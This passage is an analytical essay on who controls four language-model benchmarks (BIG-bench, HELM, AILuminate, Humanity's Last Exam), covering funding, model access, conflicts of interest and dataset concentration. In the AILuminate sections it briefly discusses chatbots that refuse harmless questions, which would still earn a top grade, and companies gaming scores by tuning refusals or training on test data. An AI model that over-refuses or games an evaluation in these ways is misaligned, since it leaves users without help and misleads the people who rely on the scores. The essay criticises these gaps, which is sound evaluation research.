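BIG-bench looks like the most open of the four, since anyone could propose a task and the files are public. But contributors need approval from someone with rights over Google's account to correct a task. Their main protection is that they can copy the files and run their own version. The HELM team did something similar. Liang and colleagues report that its software includes all the BIG-bench tasks, so researchers can run them on any model HELM supports.

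Copying BIG-bench's files doesn't give anyone access to the models tested. The organisers published results for OpenAI's models and for Google models that outsiders couldn't use. A contributor who suspected that a bad prompt had lowered a Google model's score on their task couldn't repeat the run to check. The organisers also chose which models to include and how to run them, so they largely determined what the benchmark could show about larger models.

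To extrapolate to larger models, a researcher needs results for several sizes of the same model. Outsiders could pay to test such a series from OpenAI, but they couldn't pay to test Google's internal models. In HELM's tests, the fees for OpenAI's original GPT-3 series ranged from $169 for the smallest model to $8,440 for the largest.

Contributors gave up control over the runs in exchange for results that few of them could have produced themselves.

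### What HELM cost and who paid

HELM's headline figure of $38,001 in model fees is based on the companies' prices at the time, not on what Stanford spent. Bommasani and colleagues explain that AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI gave the team credits for their models.

The total also doesn't match the list of costs for each model in the HELM paper:

| Company | Models | Sum of listed fees |
|---|---|---|
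| AI21 Labs | 3 | $15,027 |
| Cohere | 4 | $6,972 |
| OpenAI | 10 | $21,231 |
| All three | 17 | $43,230 |

The difference between $43,230 and $38,001 is $5,229, exactly three times the $1,743 listed for each of the four Cohere models. Either $1,743 was the combined cost of all four, or the headline figure of $38,001 leaves out three of them.

The fees and processor time probably cost much less than people's time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 19,500 hours of processor time for the open models would have cost $39,000. At $50 an hour, the earlier rough estimate of 13,100 hours of work on HELM would come to $655,000, more than eight times the fees and processor time combined. Both rates are invented, but if they are roughly right, a university could probably have afforded the computing. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, helped to fund the work, as did Google through a partnership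 with Stanford.

Permission to test the models was harder to get. Of the 30 models HELM tested, 10 were open, 17 were available through paid services, and 3 were closed to the public. Anthropic and Microsoft gave access to the closed ones. Google and DeepMind did not provide access to PaLM, LaMDA, Gopher or Chinchilla, so the only Google models in HELM were T5 and UL2, which anyone could download.

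Google helped to pay for a benchmark that left out its strongest models. This would be odd if the money had bought favourable treatment, since Liang and colleagues expected PaLM and Gopher to be quite accurate. Their absence shows that companies have a different kind of power, because a university that can publish embarrassing results for any model it can access still can't make a company take part in a comparison.

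The three most accurate models in HELM came from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft with Nvidia, and the team had received credits or private access for all three. This doesn't by itself show favouritism, because AI21 Labs and Cohere also gave credits and their models did not reach the top three, and companies with strong models have more reason to let outsiders test them. Anyone can check the scoring from the published responses, although outsiders can't rerun the closed models.

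Dependence on credits did weaken at least one test. The HELM team gave models the openings of copyrighted books and measured how much of the following text they reproduced. A model can produce different text each time, so several attempts would give a better idea of the worst case. Because credits were limited, the team made only one attempt per prompt, and Liang and colleagues warn that the results may be underpowered. If a model reproduces a passage in 5% of attempts, the chance of catching it at least once in 20 attempts is:

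`1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64`

A single attempt would catch it only 5% of the time. The companies had an obvious interest in this test finding little. A shortage of credits is enough to explain the design, but the design could have made their models look safer whether or not anyone intended that.

The companies also controlled the models during the tests. Liang and colleagues note that a company could have updated its model partway through the evaluation, and they had to assume that none did.

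### How MLCommons makes decisions

MLCommons has a more elaborate structure. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, and its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. Its open working group decided AILuminate's design by consensus, including which hazards to test, but Ghosh and colleagues report that the group's members were mainly researchers and engineers. MLCommons's contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

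According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a core team of leads organised the work on the trial version and held four meetings a week, which typically had more than 100 participants. A few co-authors did most of the work on the list of hazards over ten weeks, with suggestions from the meetings. They also interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing lists.

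This is a sensible way to write a complicated document, but it gives the people who write the drafts much more influence than the others. If 100 people split equally among four one-hour meetings, each would have 2.4 minutes to speak. Consensus also favours people who can attend every week, which is easier for someone whose employer pays for the time than for an unpaid volunteer at a small charity.

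The suppliers who wrote AILuminate's prompts have even less control. MLCommons owns the prompts and may release them under a public licence. It also hired Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two hazard categories that the working group had already defined, hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture.

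Ghosh and colleagues concede that AILuminate had no public comment period, a common step in making global policy. MLCommons had released the trial version partly to get feedback, so outsiders could object. But an informal request mostly reaches people who already follow the project. In a formal comment period, an organisation publishes a draft, sets a deadline and usually responds to the main objections. Outsiders might have questioned the decision to write AILuminate's standard in American English and in line with American cultural norms, even though the benchmark is meant for global use.

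### Sponsors and tested companies

MLCommons released its first AILuminate results for systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because it judged these companies to be of greatest public interest. The AILuminate paper by Ghosh and colleagues has 102 authors. Eight of them worked for Google or Meta, including Peter Mattson of Google, one of the three chairs. None worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, although the acknowledgements include an OpenAI employee. Google and Meta therefore had more opportunity than the other two companies to influence the benchmark's design.

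Companies that sponsored AILuminate could also choose to have their systems included in the results. This could make sponsors look better as a group even if every grade is accurate. A company can ask for the practice prompts, which come from the same pool as the official ones, and get a reasonable idea of how its system will do before opting in. If only five of ten sponsors had systems that would be graded "Good" or better, and only those five opted in, readers would see five sponsors with good grades and none with bad ones. MLCommons could largely fix this by naming the sponsors that declined.

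The choice of models to judge whether responses are acceptable creates another possible conflict of interest. Ghosh and colleagues considered models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. They recognised that a judge might be biased towards systems from its own developer, so they used several. But MLCommons keeps the final selection secret, so outsiders can't check whether the biases cancel out.

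Against these conflicts, MLCommons has fairly strict rules for companies that publish results:

- A company may not train a system on the test data, according to the rules for the trial version.
- MLCommons discourages tricks that raise a grade without making a system safer, such as tuning it to refuse questions on the listed hazards.
- If a company advertises a result, the product must have the same model weights, standing instructions and safety features as the system that MLCommons tested.
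- The company must name the version of the benchmark and describe results from retired versions as obsolete.

MLCommons relies on technical measures and periodic declarations from developers to check that they comply. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, correct false claims in public and permanently ban a system, even for an accidental violation.

The threat of a ban is probably more credible against a small company than a large one. MLCommons would lose very little by banning an obscure start-up, but a results page without Google or OpenAI would be much less useful to buyers. If MLCommons published every violation and how it responded, outsiders could see whether it treated companies equally.

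Secret prompts and judges make it harder for developers to cheat, but only if the people with access to them don't help to build the systems under test. This is a concern because the working group includes employees of tested companies. Without revealing any prompts, MLCommons could reassure outsiders by publishing how many people have access to the official set and who employs them.

### Who controls Humanity's Last Exam

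The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI set the rules for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors could revise their questions and answer experts' objections, but they had a say only over individual items. The prizes totalled $500,000, about 13 times HELM's headline figure for model fees. The organisers could use this money to attract experts, and a university team might have struggled to offer as much.

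Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and can supply data written by experts. It had a commercial reason to want low scores, because an exam that reveals gaps in models' expert knowledge helps advertise that data. The filter kept mainly questions that the models had failed, which suited this interest. But the organisers also needed hard questions to separate the leading models, so the filter is weak evidence of their motives.

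The organisers' response to errors is more informative, because they had a reason to protect the exam's reputation. They published their own estimates of how often experts disputed the answers, which suggests they cared about more than reputation. But they chose a counting rule that gave a lower rate than FutureHouse's, so it helped that an outside company could examine the public questions, although outsiders cannot check the private set in this way.

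### Twelve institutions

The best-known evidence on concentration in the wider field comes from Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. In June 2021 they downloaded records from Papers With Code, a website that tracked which machine-learning papers used which datasets, and linked each dataset to the institution of the last author of the paper that introduced it. More than half of the resulting 43,140 uses, which covered 1,933 datasets, involved datasets from twelve institutions.

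They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For n datasets with x₁ to xₙ uses, it is:

`G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average x)`

Suppose papers in one area of research use four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The sum of the differences is 360, the average is 25, and G is 360/800, or 0.45. Koch and colleagues multiply by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples, which raises G to 0.60. The median across areas of research in 2020 was also 0.60. Across institutions, the coefficient had risen above 0.80. The highest national figure for income inequality they cite is South Africa's, at 0.63.

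*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) also found heavy concentration in records from Papers With Code, where the most popular 10% of language datasets accounted for as many papers as the other 90%. This neither supports nor weakens the finding about institutions, because many different institutions could have built the popular datasets.

The count of twelve institutions is limited evidence about large collaborations. The records end before any of the four projects published its results, and Koch and colleagues found that concentration within areas of research grew more slowly for language than for the field as a whole. Their method also credits each dataset to the last author's institution, so it would credit BIG-bench, a collaboration of 132 institutions, to only one. That would badly misrepresent who did the work. It would be less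 misleading about who had control, since Google hosted the files and only two companies had promised to run the large models.

HELM fits the pattern more directly. Liang and colleagues cite the finding and acknowledge that their benchmark continues the trend. They also credit their centre's relationships with AI companies for the access to models they needed. A less famous university with the same ideas might have been unable to test the same models.

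### Capture or the price of running a benchmark?

Concentration may mean that powerful institutions have gained control of the field's tests. Koch and colleagues argue that successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain ever more prestige, and that those institutions can then influence what everyone else studies. They do not claim to have shown this influence. They add that concentration can also have innocent causes, because researchers need common tests to compare results, and large datasets can be expensive to build or require data that few organisations hold.

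A consortium such as MLCommons can also sign contracts with suppliers, keep prompts confidential, enforce a trademark, pay for upkeep and take responsibility for dangerous material, all of which would be much harder for a loose group of volunteers. Vidgen and colleagues, for example, chose not to publish models' responses to the trial version because some might help people cause harm.

Both explanations predict concentration, so more counts of institutions won't distinguish between them. It would be more useful to examine cases where an organiser or funder would have preferred one design but users would have been better off with another.

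The clearest evidence for capture in Koch and colleagues' paper comes from face recognition. Four of the eight most-used datasets were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four accounted for about a third of uses. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, had become a standard resource by the time a privacy controversy led to its withdrawal. The interests of the people in its photographs conflicted with those of its funders.

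AILuminate is more mixed. Its hazards include privacy, defamation and intellectual property, which are all awkward subjects for AI companies. When the benchmark came out, no system had a low enough rate of violating responses to earn the top grade. Companies that controlled the design would probably have made that grade easier to get. However, the benchmark tests only a chatbot's responses to prompts, so a company can do well on intellectual property regardless of whose work it used for training.

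The other grades depend on a comparison with small open models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. This may be a lenient standard for a large company's best product, particularly one with extra safety filters. But MLCommons has a good practical reason for using open models, since it can keep running them after a company would have retired a closed one.

The published formula for the reference also limits one company's influence more than a committee's choice of reference would. MLCommons uses the worse score of the two best small models. If their rates of violating responses are 1% and 1.5%, the reference rate is 1.5%. A company that released a new small model with a rate of 0.2% would lower the reference only to 1%, the score of the previous best model. It would need to release two very safe models to lower the reference further.

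A more serious problem is that the benchmark does not test whether chatbots refuse harmless questions. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicine will never give dangerous medical advice, but it will be useless to many people. The trial version included harmless prompts from a typical user, which Vidgen and colleagues say could have tested for excessive refusals, but they lacked the resources to judge the responses. The imaginary users in version 1.0 are all malicious or vulnerable, and the grades count only violating responses, so a chatbot that refused everything would be graded "Excellent". The rule against tuning a system to refuse particular topics gives some protection, but only if MLCommons notices when it is broken.

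Cost is a plausible explanation for this gap, since somebody would have to write a second standard and train judges to apply it. But the gap suits the companies, because it is usually easier to make a chatbot more cautious than to make it both safe and helpful. Rivalry between the companies wouldn't necessarily correct it. Google's employees have good reason to object to a rule that favours Meta, and Meta's to one that favours Google, but neither group has much reason to object to a rule that makes good grades easier for both companies. A mixed board and working group therefore protect better against biased rankings than against a test that is too easy for everyone. The strongest objections to an easy test would have to come from buyers, users and independent researchers.

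On balance, cost and access explain the design of the four projects better than corporate capture does, although several of the compromises happened to help companies. Research on large teams led to the prediction that a small group would make the main decisions and that contributors would have no formal way to overrule it. This prediction fits HELM and Humanity's Last Exam well, and BIG-bench fairly well, although BIG-bench contributors had wide freedom over their own tasks. AILuminate is a partial exception because deciding by consensus gave participants a formal role, even if a few people wrote the first drafts.

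If cost is the main cause of concentration, asking more people to contribute won't do much to spread control. Koch and colleagues similarly recommend substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions to build datasets in general, because rewarding researchers for this work may not be enough. For language-model benchmarks, that funding would have to come with access to the models, because a group with money but no access could write a test and still have to ask a company to run it.
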